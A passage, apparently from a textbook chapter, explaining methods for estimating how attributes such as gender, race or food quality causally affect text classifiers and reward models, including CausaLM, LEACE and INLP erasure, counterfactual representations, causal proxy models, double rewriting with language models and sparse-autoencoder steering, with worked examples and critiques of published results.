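CausaLM's estimates are never off by more than 0.039, and they rise with the true effect of race, from almost nothing to about a third. The difference in means is off by 0.19 on average. It is at a disadvantage here because it averages signed scores, so opposite changes cancel, while the true effects in the table average unsigned changes.

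One entry in the difference-in-means column may be a misprint. For race in the balanced version, Feder and colleagues report an estimate of 0.08 with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.014, which is impossible because the lower bound exceeds the upper bound. An estimate of 0.008 with an interval from 0.002 to 0.014 would make sense, and it would be closer to the true effect of 0.014 than CausaLM's estimate of 0.046. However, they discuss the figure as an overestimate, so 0.08 could be right.

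### What else separates the two classifiers

TReATE compares two separately trained classifiers, which would disagree somewhat even if their encoders contained the same information. Because the estimate adds up absolute differences, these disagreements don't cancel. They keep the estimate from falling to zero, which matters most when the true effect is small. The results fit this explanation. CausaLM overestimated all five true effects below 0.3 and underestimated all four above it, and for race in the balanced version its estimate was more than three times the true effect.

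As a control, Feder and colleagues trained another copy of BERT on the same texts with only the hidden-word task, without trying to remove any attribute. The distance between the classifier using this copy and the original would measure how much of an estimate comes from retraining alone, but the main results don't include this comparison.

CausaLM also can only remove an attribute, while the true effects for gender and race are measured by switching it. Suppose a classifier gives a sentence a 0.7 probability of joy when it is about a woman and 0.5 when it is about a man. Switching the gender changes the probability by 0.2. A classifier that can't detect gender, trained on equal numbers of men and women, would give the sentence about 0.6 in both cases, a change of only 0.1. Perfect removal should therefore recover about half the effect of a switch. CausaLM's estimates for gender and race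 were close to the full effect or above it, so part of each estimate probably came from something other than the loss of the attribute. Feder and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch as a limitation. It doesn't arise for adjectives, because the counterfactual reviews have no adjectives.

An auditor can run some checks on the altered encoder without counterfactual texts. Feder and colleagues trained new classifiers to predict the studied attribute from it. These classifiers were only slightly more accurate than chance for gender and adjectives, and somewhat more accurate for race and the topic of a review. Accuracy on the control attributes fell by 2 to 10 percentage points. The researchers also trained classifiers on the aggressive race data, which has a planted correlation, and tested them on balanced sentences without it. The original classifier was right on 92.2% of these sentences and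 the classifier on the altered encoder on 97%, which suggests that the altered encoder had lost the misleading clue.

Topics were harder to test because nobody can delete a review's topic and leave a readable text, so Feder and colleagues checked whether the estimates looked plausible. They trained an encoder to forget the topic most typical of film reviews. In the balanced version, the estimated effect was 0.207 on film reviews and 0.140 on electronics reviews. This is weak evidence, since removing anything typical of film reviews from the encoder would produce the same pattern. Adding a second control topic lowered the film review estimate to 0.190 in the balanced version, but the estimate stayed about the same in the aggressive version (0.605 and 0.607).

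The auditor has to choose the control attributes from their causal graph, and the encoder may lose any attribute they leave out. Feder and colleagues give the example of clinical notes, where a doctor's wordy style may correlate with a certain type of patient. Someone studying the effect of style would need to know which features of the note to protect.

Some causal graphs make it impossible to remove one concept from a representation without losing information about another. Suppose depression is one of several conditions that lead a doctor to recommend a treatment, and a patient's note mentions both the depression and the recommendation. An encoder can't lose all information about the depression and keep everything about the recommendation, because the recommendation is evidence of depression. According to Feder and colleagues, the estimate then includes both the direct effect of the depression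 and its effect through the recommendation. If depression alone determines the recommendation, they say the method can't estimate the effect of either.

### Linear erasure

CausaLM requires a new round of training for each attribute. Linear erasure instead applies a fixed formula to the representations of an existing encoder, so it needs little computation.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), as described in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025), trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the representation, then projects the representation onto the directions the classifier does not use. It repeats these two steps on the projected representation until no linear classifier can predict the attribute.

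LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) reaches the same goal in one step, with the smallest possible average squared change to the representation. For an attribute with two values, the formula is

$$r(E) = E - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{+1/2}(E - \mu)$$

where *E* is the representation, μ its mean and Σ its covariance matrix, which records how strongly the numbers in the representation vary together. Multiplying by Σ<sup>+1/2</sup>, the (pseudo-)inverse of the square root of Σ, rescales the space so that its directions are uncorrelated and vary equally. *P* then picks out the one direction along which the two groups of texts have different means, and Σ<sup>1/2</sup> returns to the original scale before the subtraction. Afterwards, the groups have the same mean representation. That is exactly the condition for linear guardedness, under which no linear predictor of the attribute can do better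 than a constant guess.

The earlier example of 1,000 reviews shows what these operations do to a correlated attribute. Suppose the representation consists of two numbers, *F* for the food and *S* for the service, each +1 for good and −1 for bad. The classifier's score is 0.55 + 0.25*F* + 0.1*S*, which is the earlier rule rewritten for this coding. *F* and *S* are equal in 800 of the 1,000 reviews.

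| Food | Service | Reviews | Original score | Only food removed | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | 400 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| good | bad | 100 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| bad | good | 100 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| bad | bad | 400 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.51 |

Setting only *F* to zero would move each score by 0.25, half the true effect of 0.5, as we would expect from removal. INLP starts with this step, because the first linear classifier relies on *F*. But the service verdict still predicts the food verdict in 80% of the reviews, so INLP trains a second classifier, which relies on *S*, and removes *S* too. Every review now scores 0.55. The 800 reviews whose verdicts agree have moved by 0.35 and the other 200 by 0.15. The average is 0.31 rather than 0.25 because the estimated effect of food now includes part of the effect of service.

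LEACE also gives 0.31. The average service number is +0.6 among good-food reviews and −0.6 among bad-food reviews, so LEACE subtracts 0.6*F* from the service number to make the groups equal. The resulting scores, in the final column, each differ from the original by 0.31, half the confounded difference in means of 0.62. In general, when the representation encodes an attribute exactly, LEACE subtracts from each text's representation the difference between its group's mean and the overall mean. If the classifier's score is linear in the representation, the score changes by the difference between the group's mean score and the overall mean score. Explaining such a classifier with LEACE therefore gives an auditor the difference in means in another form, with all of its confounding.

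Feder and colleagues offer a similar explanation for INLP's results on EEEC, suggesting that it may overestimate effects because it does nothing to preserve the control attributes. This can't be the whole reason, because INLP estimated the effect of race at 0.591 in the balanced data, where race was almost unrelated to mood and the true effect was 0.014. Each extra round of INLP removes another direction from the representation, along with anything else that direction encodes, so many rounds can damage the prediction in general. Feder and colleagues also computed the INLP figures with INLP's default classification algorithm, so the estimates may include differences between two kinds of classifier. INLP's estimate rose only from 0.591 to 0.650 as the true effect of race rose from 0.014 to 0.345, so it was a poor measure of how much the classifier relied on race.

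### What erasure leaves behind and what it damages

After LEACE, the example's representation still contains the food verdict. The remaining number, *S* − 0.6*F*, is 0.4 or −1.6 for reviews that praise the food and 1.6 or −0.4 for reviews that criticise it. No linear predictor can recover the verdict from this number, but a rule that checks which of the four values occurred would recover it every time. The classifier also still responds to the verdict, though the erasure has reversed its effect. In the final column, a review with good service scores 0.59 if it praises the food and 0.71 if it criticises it.

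He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this is unavoidable. Suppose two yes-or-no attributes are correlated, and an analyst erases one of them so that no linear predictor can find it in the texts as a whole. Then either the representation loses its linear signal about the other attribute, or the erased attribute remains linearly readable among texts that share the same value of the other. In the example, food remains readable among reviews with the same service verdict, and the signal for service is also weaker, with the average service number among good-service reviews falling from 1 to 0.64.

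He and colleagues tested LEACE on hospital chest X-rays and on photographs of faces from CelebA, where they studied 85 pairs of attributes. On the faces, the erased attribute remained detectable within groups in all four models they tried. On the X-rays, the presence of a chest tube remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though an attack that ignored the diagnosis did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone. The theorem concerns representations in general, so it also applies to text.

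Their alternative, TC-LEACE, erases an attribute within each group of texts that share the other label. In the restaurant example, it would remove the food verdict and leave the service number intact. A linear classifier could still guess the food verdict correctly for 80% of the reviews, because good service goes with good food in these reviews. This outcome is right for an explanation, since back-door adjustment also compares texts within groups. The usual check on an erasure, whether a new classifier can still predict the attribute, can therefore be misleading when attributes are correlated. It may reject a correct representation or accept one that has lost part of the control attribute. He et al. add that a linear classifier's failure to predict the attribute on the data used to fit LEACE is no evidence of a good erasure, since LEACE guarantees that failure.

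The same conflict appears in CausaLM's loss function. If the control attribute predicts the studied one, an encoder that keeps the control attribute cannot also make the studied one unpredictable, so the two loss terms work against each other. This problem was probably small in EEEC, because Feder and colleagues chose the names themselves.

Removing one attribute from a representation can damage another, even if the two are uncorrelated in the texts, because their directions may overlap. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) considers two attributes whose directions have a cosine of ρ. Removing the first by an ordinary perpendicular projection leaves a share 1 − ρ² of the second direction's squared length, or 64% if ρ is 0.6. A slanted projection can remove the first attribute and keep the second whole, but it has to stretch some other representations by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 1.25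 if ρ is 0.6 and 3.2 if ρ is 0.95. If the two directions are the same, no linear operation can separate the attributes.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) introduces a method that keeps linear guardedness while preserving the representation's relation to the task label. The theorem of He and colleagues implies that the erased attribute must then remain readable among texts with the same task label whenever the attribute and the label are correlated.

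Other research aims to stop nonlinear predictors from recovering the attribute as well. According to *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), they can still do so after linear erasure, and preventing this remains largely an open problem. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, propose a gradual method and track how much useful information the representation loses as protection increases. The loss is smaller with more capable models, whose representations separate attributes better.

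When explaining a trained classifier, whether it uses what remains of the attribute after erasure matters more than whether a new predictor could recover the attribute. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* that earlier criticism of erasure had tested only whether a model could learn to use the attribute again after further training. If the auditor edits the representation just before a final linear layer, that layer can't use nonlinear traces of the attribute, although it can still respond to the attribute within groups, as in the example. If several layers follow the edit, they may use the nonlinear traces as well as the attribute within groups.

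### Removal compared with switching

Canby and colleagues evaluate interventions on two criteria. Completeness measures how fully an intervention changes the target attribute, and selectivity measures how little it changes the others. They define reliability as the harmonic mean of the two, so an intervention with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.5 has a reliability of 0.64. An intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective, but its reliability is zero because its completeness is zero.

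Canby and colleagues run their experiments on BERT, using sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door" with the verb hidden. BERT must choose "lock" or "locks" depending on whether the subject, "boy", is singular or plural. A good intervention changes the encoded number of "boy" without changing that of "keys". They check this with separate predictors, trained on different sentences in which the two numbers are statistically independent. Otherwise, a predictor for "boy" might partly rely on "keys" and make an intervention appear to cause damage it had not caused.

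They compared two removal methods, INLP and RLACE, with four methods that switch the attribute to its other value. One extends INLP by moving the representation to the other side of its linear classifiers' boundaries. The others train a small neural network to predict the attribute, then adjust the representation until the network predicts the opposite value, without changing any number by more than a set amount.

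All four switching methods were more complete and more reliable than the removal methods in every layer of BERT, but no method was reliable in all layers. The nonlinear methods did better in the early and middle layers, and the linear one in the later layers. The more reliable interventions also had a greater effect on BERT's choice of verb, so an unreliable intervention may lead an auditor to underestimate how much a model uses an attribute. The experiments cover one model and one grammatical attribute with two values, which is much simpler than a diner's opinion of the food.

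Switching can have side effects too. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, measured them in models that write text. They inferred random choices that could have produced a sentence a model had written, then altered the model and had it write the sentence again with the same choices, so that any difference came from the alteration. The sentences continued openings from Wikipedia that were unrelated to the alterations, so they should have stayed the same. One alteration shifted the model's representations so that biographies of men resembled biographies of women. Even the most precise technique, which edits a single fact in the model's parameters, changed 10 to 15% of the characters, and the others changed more. One changed word in generated text alters all the later ones, so these figures would overstate the side effects on a classifier,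 which makes only one prediction. But they confirm that an alteration aimed at one attribute also affects others.

### Regression-based counterfactual representations

In *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, Lemberger and Saillenfest turn linear erasure into a method of switching. They split each representation into a part *x*<sup>∥</sup>, which carries all the linear information about the attribute, and a part *x*<sup>⊥</sup>, which carries none. For an attribute with *k* values, the first part has only *k* − 1 dimensions. To set the attribute to a new value *z*, they keep *x*<sup>⊥</sup> and replace *x*<sup>∥</sup> with a prediction:

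$$x_{Z \leftarrow z} = \big(\,W(z)\,x^{\perp} + b(z),\;\; x^{\perp}\,\big)$$

The weights *W*(*z*) and the constant *b*(*z*) come from a regression of *x*<sup>∥</sup> on *x*<sup>⊥</sup>, fitted only to texts that have the value *z*. For the lobster review, the regression predicts the missing part from reviews that criticise the food and otherwise have a similar representation. The auditor then runs the existing classifier on the new representation. Unlike CausaLM, this method needs no second classifier and lets the auditor try each value of the attribute separately.

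Lemberger and Saillenfest show that the result is the expected counterfactual under a causal graph in which nothing influences both the attribute and the rest of the representation. This assumption fails for restaurant reviews, so the method's estimates are confounded. The erasure step gives both groups of reviews the same average *x*<sup>⊥</sup>, and a least-squares regression passes through the averages of the data it is fitted to. So if we set the food verdict to "good" in all the bad-food reviews, their average new representation equals the average representation of the real good-food reviews. For a classifier whose score is linear in the representation, the estimated average effect then equals the difference in means. In the example of 1,000 reviews, the method returns 0.62 instead of 0.5.

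Published results on CEBaB are consistent with this problem. Lemberger and Saillenfest trained a linear classifier on BERT's representations and compared their estimates with its responses to human edits. The table gives the average change in stars when a verdict goes from negative to positive.

| Aspect | Measured with human edits | Counterfactual representations |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.83 | 2.15 |
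| Service | 1.36 | 2.02 |
| Ambiance | 1.24 | 1.73 |
| Noise | 0.73 | 0.53 |

They describe the two sets of figures as well aligned. The four aspects are in the same order in both, but the estimate for service is 49% too high, which nearly closes the gap between service and food. Diners who praise one of these aspects probably tend to praise the others, which would explain overestimates like these but not the underestimate for noise.

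For individual reviews, the method had a lower L2 error than label matching (0.71 compared with 0.81) and a lower norm difference (0.41 compared with 0.49). But its cosine distance was slightly worse (0.87 compared with 0.83), so it estimated the size of the effects better than their direction.

Lemberger and Saillenfest also tested the method on an extended version of EEEC with 40,000 texts and three racial groups. When the classifier was trained on data in which gender and mood were correlated, the true effect of gender was 0.225 and the estimate was 0.280. For race, the figures were 0.192 and 0.211. When it was trained on balanced data, the true effect of gender was 0.159 and the estimate was only 0.013. These figures are half the sum of the absolute changes, so they are half as large as CausaLM's for the same change in the prediction.

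The estimate for balanced data is probably low because it measures a different "effect of gender" from the true effect. The classifier had no reason to learn a general response to gender, so moving a representation along the gender direction changed little. Replacing "Heidi" with "Hugh" still changed the prediction, because the classifier responded to the particular names. The true effect in this test averages the sizes of the changes and ignores their direction, so these responses add up instead of cancelling, much as they did when Yang and colleagues paraphrased medical questions. The estimate of 0.013 might be more useful to an auditor looking for systematic bias than to an applicant whose own name changed the prediction.

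In the correlated data, most of the error came from a minority of texts. After Lemberger and Saillenfest left out the third of the texts whose counterfactual representations were furthest from the true ones, the correlation between the true and estimated individual effects of gender exceeded 0.75. An auditor can't leave out these texts, because identifying them requires the true counterfactuals.

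Switching to a particular value is most useful when an auditor wants to know which group a classifier treats differently. Lemberger and Saillenfest applied the method to a classifier that guesses occupations from short online biographies. Among men it correctly classified as interior designers after their gender was switched, the classifier had originally guessed "architect" for 38%. The method recovered eight of the ten pairs of occupations that an earlier study had found by swapping pronouns and other gender words in the texts.

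### Causal proxy models

The methods so far infer counterfactual representations from real texts. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues instead train a proxy model *P* on pairs of a review *x* and an approximate counterfactual *x̃*. *P* starts as a copy of the classifier *f* and learns to predict *f*'s output for *x̃* from only *x* and the requested change.

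Its training combines two goals. One is to imitate the classifier on ordinary reviews:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{mimic}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\, P(x)\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy, which measures how far one set of label probabilities is from another. The other goal is to predict the classifier's output on the counterfactual. The two versions of the method differ in how the stand-in learns which change the auditor wants.

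In the input-token version, each possible change, such as "food becomes negative", has its own artificial word *t*, which the researchers append to the review:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{in}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(\tilde{x}),\, P(x;\, t)\big)$$

To explain a new review, the auditor appends the word for the desired change, runs the stand-in on the extended review, and subtracts the classifier's output on the original review from the stand-in's output.

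In the hidden-state version, the review stays as it is, and the change happens inside the stand-in. Wu and colleagues reserve a block of numbers in one of its layers for each aspect. For BERT, this is a block of 192 numbers in the tenth layer. To change the food verdict to negative, they run the stand-in on any other review *s* that criticises the food, copy that review's food block, and paste it into the computation for *x*:

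$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{hi}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(\tilde{x}),\, P_{H \leftarrow H_s}(x)\big)$$

*H* is the food block, and *H<sub>s</sub>* is the set of values it takes for the other review, *s*. Even if *s* has good service and *x* has bad service, the correct answer is always the one for *x̃*, in which only the food has changed. The stand-in can therefore reduce its error only by storing the food verdict in that block and keeping the service verdict out of it. Training also helps with this by having a small network predict the verdict on each aspect from its block.

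Wu and colleagues used two kinds of pairs, CEBaB's human edits and 74,574 pairs of reviews that have the same labels on every aspect except one, as in label matching. The table gives the errors for the BERT classifier on CEBaB's test reviews. Its first row gives the best earlier result on each distance, so the results in that row may come from different methods.

| Method | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
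|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result for each distance | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Input-token version, matched pairs | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Input-token version, human edits | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Hidden-state version, human edits | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

More data alone doesn't explain the improvement. The S-Learner, the regression on attribute labels, had the same additional texts, but its L2 error for BERT only fell from 0.74 to 0.73. It wasn't trained on pairs, so it had no examples of how the classifier's output changes between a review and its counterfactual.

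The results with human edits are the best in the table, but few auditors have thousands of such edits. Workers with the same instructions also wrote both the training edits and the test edits, so the stand-in may have learned some of their editing habits. The results with matched pairs are a better guide to what most auditors could achieve, provided they have attribute labels.

A stand-in trained on matched pairs is closely related to matching. For a given review *x*, its training data can contain several matches, which resemble *x* but differ in one label, and the cross-entropy is lowest when the stand-in predicts the average of their scores. This averaging smooths out the wording of any particular match. Gat and colleagues obtained a similar benefit by averaging ten matches. Like label matching, the stand-in therefore can't separate the studied verdict from an unlabelled feature, such as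 length, that tends to accompany it.

The stand-in also predicts the classifier's response without running the classifier on a changed text. With matching, the auditor can read the matched review and judge whether the comparison is fair, but a stand-in returns only a number. If a new review is unlike the training reviews, that number may be wrong without any sign of it.

The hidden-state version partly remedies this, because the auditor can trace which words influence each block. Wu and colleagues did this for a review that complains about loud music and tasteless decorations but praises the friendly waiters and delicious pasta. For the noise block, the word "loud" had the strongest negative influence. For the service block, "friendly" and "waiter" had strong positive influences, but so did "delicious", which suggests that the block also held some of the sentiment about food. The same analysis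 of the original classifier did not show this separation between aspects.

A stand-in can also make predictions, so Wu and colleagues suggest using it in place of the classifier. On the star ratings, the hidden-state version trained on human edits had a macro-F1 of 0.69, compared with 0.70 for BERT. Its explanations were also more accurate for its own predictions than for BERT's, with an L2 error of 0.38 instead of 0.45. Replacing the classifier could work for a developer who has not yet released one, but it would not help an auditor who wants to know why a hiring classifier rejected last year's applicants, because the original model scored them.

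## Rewriting the text with a language model

A language model can write an edited text for the auditor to read, whereas edited representations and stand-in models give only a score. If the auditor asks for a version of the lobster review with good service, the model may return "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter." The auditor runs the classifier on the new review and subtracts the original review's score from the result. This requires only the classifier's outputs, so the auditor can reuse the same rewrites to explain any number of classifiers.

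### From the causal graph to the prompt

Gat and colleagues base the prompt on the causal graph. The prompt gives the studied attribute and its new value, then lists the confounding attributes that the model should leave unchanged. In the graph for restaurant reviews, the confounding attributes for service are food, ambiance and noise. A prompt for the lobster review could read: "Change the service from negative to positive. Keep the food positive, the ambiance positive and the noise unmentioned." The noise instruction matters because a model adding praise for the service might also describe the room as pleasantly quiet.

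Mediating attributes go on the list only if the auditor wants the direct effect. For the total effect, the auditor leaves them off and can add that the change might affect them. Suppose the auditor wants the effect of bad food and believes that a bad meal can sour a diner's opinion of the decor:

| Effect | Keep fixed | May respond | Possible rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | service, noise, ambiance | nothing | Terrible lobster and rude waiter, but excellent decor. |
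| Total | service, noise | ambiance | Terrible lobster, gloomy decor and a rude waiter. |

The second prompt could also produce the rewrite in the first row. If an auditor knows from other data that one diner in four comes to dislike the decor, they can request both versions and weight their scores three to one.

Prompts often end with an instruction to change nothing else, which can hold more of the text constant than the causal graph requires. If the review ends with "four stars from me", the diner's opinion of the food helped to determine that rating, so the rating should be free to change with the opinion. A model that makes the opinion negative but keeps the rating will produce a review that criticizes the lobster and still gives four stars.

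### Results on CEBaB

In 2023, Gat and colleagues tested three ways of rewriting on the same five classifiers they used to compare matching methods. In the zero-shot method, they gave ChatGPT only the instruction, and in the few-shot method, they added three worked examples to the prompt. For the third method, they trained T5, a small language model, on pairs of original reviews and human edits from CEBaB's inclusive training set. The table gives the estimation error, averaged over the classifiers and the three distance measures.

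| Rewriter | One rewrite | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, instruction only | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT, three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| T5 trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The examples helped mainly with the direction of the effect. For the BERT classifier, they reduced the cosine distance from 0.35 to 0.29 but the L2 error only from 0.47 to 0.45. Like the stand-in models trained on human edits, T5 probably benefited from learning the editing habits behind the test edits. Few auditors have human-edited pairs to train on. Current language models also follow instructions far better than the ChatGPT of 2023, so these figures are mostly of historical interest.

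Averaging ten rewrites reduced the error by 7% to 14%, less than the 12% to 20% for matching. The reduction was probably smaller because ten rewrites of one review by the same model share most of their wording and therefore many of their errors.

### What else a rewrite changes

Language models tend to correct spelling, smooth the grammar and add formatting in the texts they edit, and they often change the length. A classifier may respond to any of these changes. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) measured this problem in reward models, which score a language model's answers so that developers can train it to give higher-scoring ones. Like a classifier, a reward model takes in text and returns a number, so the question of how an attribute affects its output is the same.

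In one experiment, researchers chose an attribute that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added spelling mistakes to the reviews that did. One misspelled review began with "It" and scored −7.6. When they asked the language model GPT-4o to change only the beginning, it changed the opening to "Great to see" but also corrected every mistake, and the new version scored −5.6. An auditor who compared the two scores would conclude that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

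Tidied text is also a problem for the model that Guo and colleagues train to predict readers' responses, because that model learned from real texts. They therefore use domain adaptation, which helps a model apply what it learned from one kind of text to another. An auditor can't do this to the classifier under study, because adapting it would change the classifier being studied.

### Rewriting twice

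Reber and colleagues correct for the tidying by having GPT-4o rewrite its own rewrite. They asked it to make the second version of the film review start with a vowel again, and it returned a review beginning "It was great to see", still without spelling mistakes. This version also scored −5.6, so the difference between the two rewrites is zero, as it should be.

In symbols, let *x* be a text that has the attribute, *x*⁻ its rewrite without the attribute, and *x*⁻⁺ the rewrite of *x*⁻ that restores it. The two estimates are

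$$\hat\delta_{\text{single}} = f(x) - f(x^-), \qquad \hat\delta_{\text{double}} = f(x^{-+}) - f(x^-)$$

Suppose the score is the sum of a part *r* that depends on the attribute and a part *g* that depends on the incidental features *Z*, such as spelling, which the language model may alter. Then

$$\hat\delta_{\text{single}} = r(1) - r(0) + \big[g(Z) - g(Z^-)\big], \qquad \hat\delta_{\text{double}} = r(1) - r(0) + \big[g(Z^{-+}) - g(Z^-)\big]$$

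The bracketed term compares the author's spelling with the language model's in the single estimate, and the language model's spelling in two rewrites in the double estimate. The difference between the two rewrites averages zero if the model treats these features the same way when adding the attribute as when removing it.

A classifier that scores reviews as 0.3, plus 0.5 for good food, minus 0.1 for spelling mistakes gives these results for a misspelled version of the lobster review:

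| Text | Food | Mistakes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | good | yes | 0.7 |
| Rewrite | bad | no | 0.3 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | good | no | 0.8 |

The single estimate is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and the double estimate is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, which is correct. For a misspelled review that criticises the food, the original scores 0.2 and the rewrite 0.8, so the single estimate is 0.6, which is too high. If reviews that praise the food and reviews that criticise it are equally common and equally often misspelled, these errors cancel in the average effect. The individual effects are still wrong, and so is the average if diners who liked the food make more spelling mistakes than those who didn't.

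The double estimate can fail if the language model's incidental changes depend on the direction of the rewrite. Suppose the model adds a sentence when it turns praise into criticism and removes one when it turns criticism into praise, and the classifier subtracts 0.1 for long reviews. The bad-food version then scores 0.2 and the restored version 0.8, so the estimate is 0.6, of which 0.1 comes from length. Whether including that 0.1 is an error depends on the causal graph. If real diners also write longer complaints, length is a mediating attribute, and 0.6 is the total effect.

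The correction also fails if the incidental features change how strongly the classifier responds to the attribute. Suppose good food adds 0.5 in a well-spelled review but only 0.3 in a misspelled one. Both rewrites of the misspelled review are well spelled, so the double estimate is 0.5, but the effect in the diner's original review is 0.3. An auditor of a hiring classifier would learn how it treats corrected applications, which may differ from how it treats the ones applicants sent. Reber and colleagues prove that the double estimate is unbiased when neither problem occurs, and they present the theorem only as evidence that the method can work.

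### Experiments with reward models

In the vowel experiment, Reber and colleagues took the reviews that started with a vowel and misspelled an increasing share of their words. As that share grew, the difference in means and the single-rewrite estimate became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

They also used roughly 9,000 film reviews to estimate the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, which should be about zero. At first, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. They then raised the share of long reviews among the positive ones and lowered it among the negative ones in steps, until every positive review was long and every negative one short. The difference in means changed greatly as these shares changed. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downwards, while the double-rewrite estimate did not drift.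 In the last version of the data, length and sentiment were perfectly correlated, so only the rewrites could separate them.

On three publicly available reward models, the difference in means gave much larger effects than double rewriting for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller effects for sentiment. With one of these models, the company NCSOFT tried to remove several biases of another, including a preference for long answers. The double-rewrite estimates suggest that the NCSOFT model improved less on length than the difference in means indicated, and that it may now penalise complexity. The true effects for these models are unknown, so the evidence for the double-rewrite estimates comes from the controlled experiments. Double rewriting is cheap, at about $60 for 25,000 film reviews.

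The method needs an attribute that applies to every text. One reply in a dataset of chatbot answers asked whether the user wanted to fold clothes to the same size or perfectly square. The dataset labeled this neutral question as negative, and after two rewrites it asked about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". Such a text's score reflects the strange wording as much as the sentiment.

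### Steering with sparse autoencoders

Some attributes are hard to describe in a prompt. A researcher may know that listeners find some council speeches uncivil without knowing what in the language gives that impression. Feldman and colleagues look for candidate features inside a language model using a sparse autoencoder. This network re-expresses the model's internal activations as a long list of numbers, called features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something people can name, such as insults or Marxism.

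To produce text with more of a feature, Feldman and colleagues add its direction *d* to the activations *a* while the model writes:

$$a' = a + \alpha \lVert a \rVert d$$

Here α sets the strength. Multiplying by the length of *a* keeps the push in proportion to the activations at each word.

They took 300 texts from each of three collections: public comments at Californian council meetings, political advertisements, and Reddit comments about social groups. For each collection, they chose features that differed between two labelled classes of text, three at each of three layers in three language models. The models then wrote a reply to each text at 25 strengths of each feature, for a total of 607,500 replies. The comparison is between replies with much and little of the feature, because the models wrote new replies instead of editing the original texts.

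In a published example, a resident asks the council to ban leaf blowers, and the researchers steer the reply towards insults. The reply supports the ban at steering strength 0, opposes it at 0.2, and ridicules the resident at 0.5. Between the first two replies, the intensity of the insult feature hardly rises (from −0.016 to −0.010), but the speaker's opinion reverses. The reversal may be due to chance, since the model could have written a different reply even without steering. Either way, comparing the classifier's scores for the replies would mix the effect of insults with the effect of the opinion.

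Feldman and colleagues therefore rank features by how steadily the measured intensity rises with the strength, multiplied by another language model's rating of the replies' coherence. Features in the middle layers ranked highest in all three models. To estimate the effect, they compare the 20% of replies with the highest measured intensity to the 20% with the lowest, adjusting for each reply's representation after removing information about the intensity from it. Their estimator predicts both the outcome and the intensity from this modified representation, then relates the residuals of the two predictions. Moderate errors in either prediction have little effect on the estimate.

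In simulations with a true average effect of 5, adjusting for the full representations left an average error of between 3.9 and 4.3, depending on the language model. Removing the information about intensity from each number in the representation reduced the error to between 1.2 and 1.6, and dropping the direction in which the representations varied most reduced it to between 1.0 and 1.2. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers computed the simulated outcomes from the same cleaned representations that the estimator adjusted for.

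The method can also fail for features that respond poorly to steering. For low-ranked features in the language model Qwen 2.5, number-by-number cleaning had an average error of 379, while dropping one direction had an error of 0.8. Feldman and colleagues note that steering with sparse autoencoders has done worse than other techniques in published benchmarks.

*Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) instead uses sparse autoencoder features as the confounding attributes to adjust for, partly because a researcher can read what each feature represents.

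### Chains of rewrites

The methods so far start from a causal graph that the auditor believes is correct. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) uses rewrites to infer a different kind of graph, which describes how a language model gets from a text to its prediction through the attributes it detects. Real texts rarely contain enough combinations of attributes for this, so the method has the language model write more texts.

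The model first classifies the texts and proposes attributes that distinguish the classes. It then labels which classes each attribute supports in each text. In the message "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light", for example, sensitivity to light supports a diagnosis of migraine. Starting from each original text, the researchers run a chain of 11 rounds. In each round, they take the attributes one at a time and ask the model to strengthen or weaken the attribute's support for a randomly chosen class.

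The model then labels the rewrite in the same way. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues keep the rewrite only if the intended attribute changed as requested and no more than one or two others changed with it. Otherwise they return it to the model with the reason for rejection and allow up to five new attempts before moving to the next attribute. Finally, an algorithm infers from the accumulated labels which attributes influence each other and the prediction.

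In their example, the rewrite "I feel a strong headache since this morning" should weaken the sensitivity to light. It removes the mention of light but also adds when the headache began, which the test can't detect if time of onset is not among the attributes. Allowing one or two side effects suits a method that needs many combinations, because the new labels record what changed. It would be too permissive for estimating the effect of a single attribute, since a change in a confounding attribute would count towards the estimate.

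Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues studied three language models on three tasks: diagnosing patients from their messages in *LIBERTy*, judging the sentiment of film reviews, and choosing the better of two answers. On the patients' messages, the models proposed attributes that matched the symptoms behind the simulated data. There is no true graph to compare the results with, so the researchers tested whether the direct causes of an attribute or prediction in the graph predict it better than other sets of attributes do.

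The direct causes did better than the average alternative in all 18 comparisons. They predicted Gemini 2 Flash's diagnoses with 67% accuracy, compared with 61% for the alternatives and 33% for guessing. This is a fairly weak test, because the alternatives include very small sets of attributes. The graph also left a third of the diagnoses unexplained, at least with the simple regression used to predict them.

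### Testing a model's explanation of its own answers

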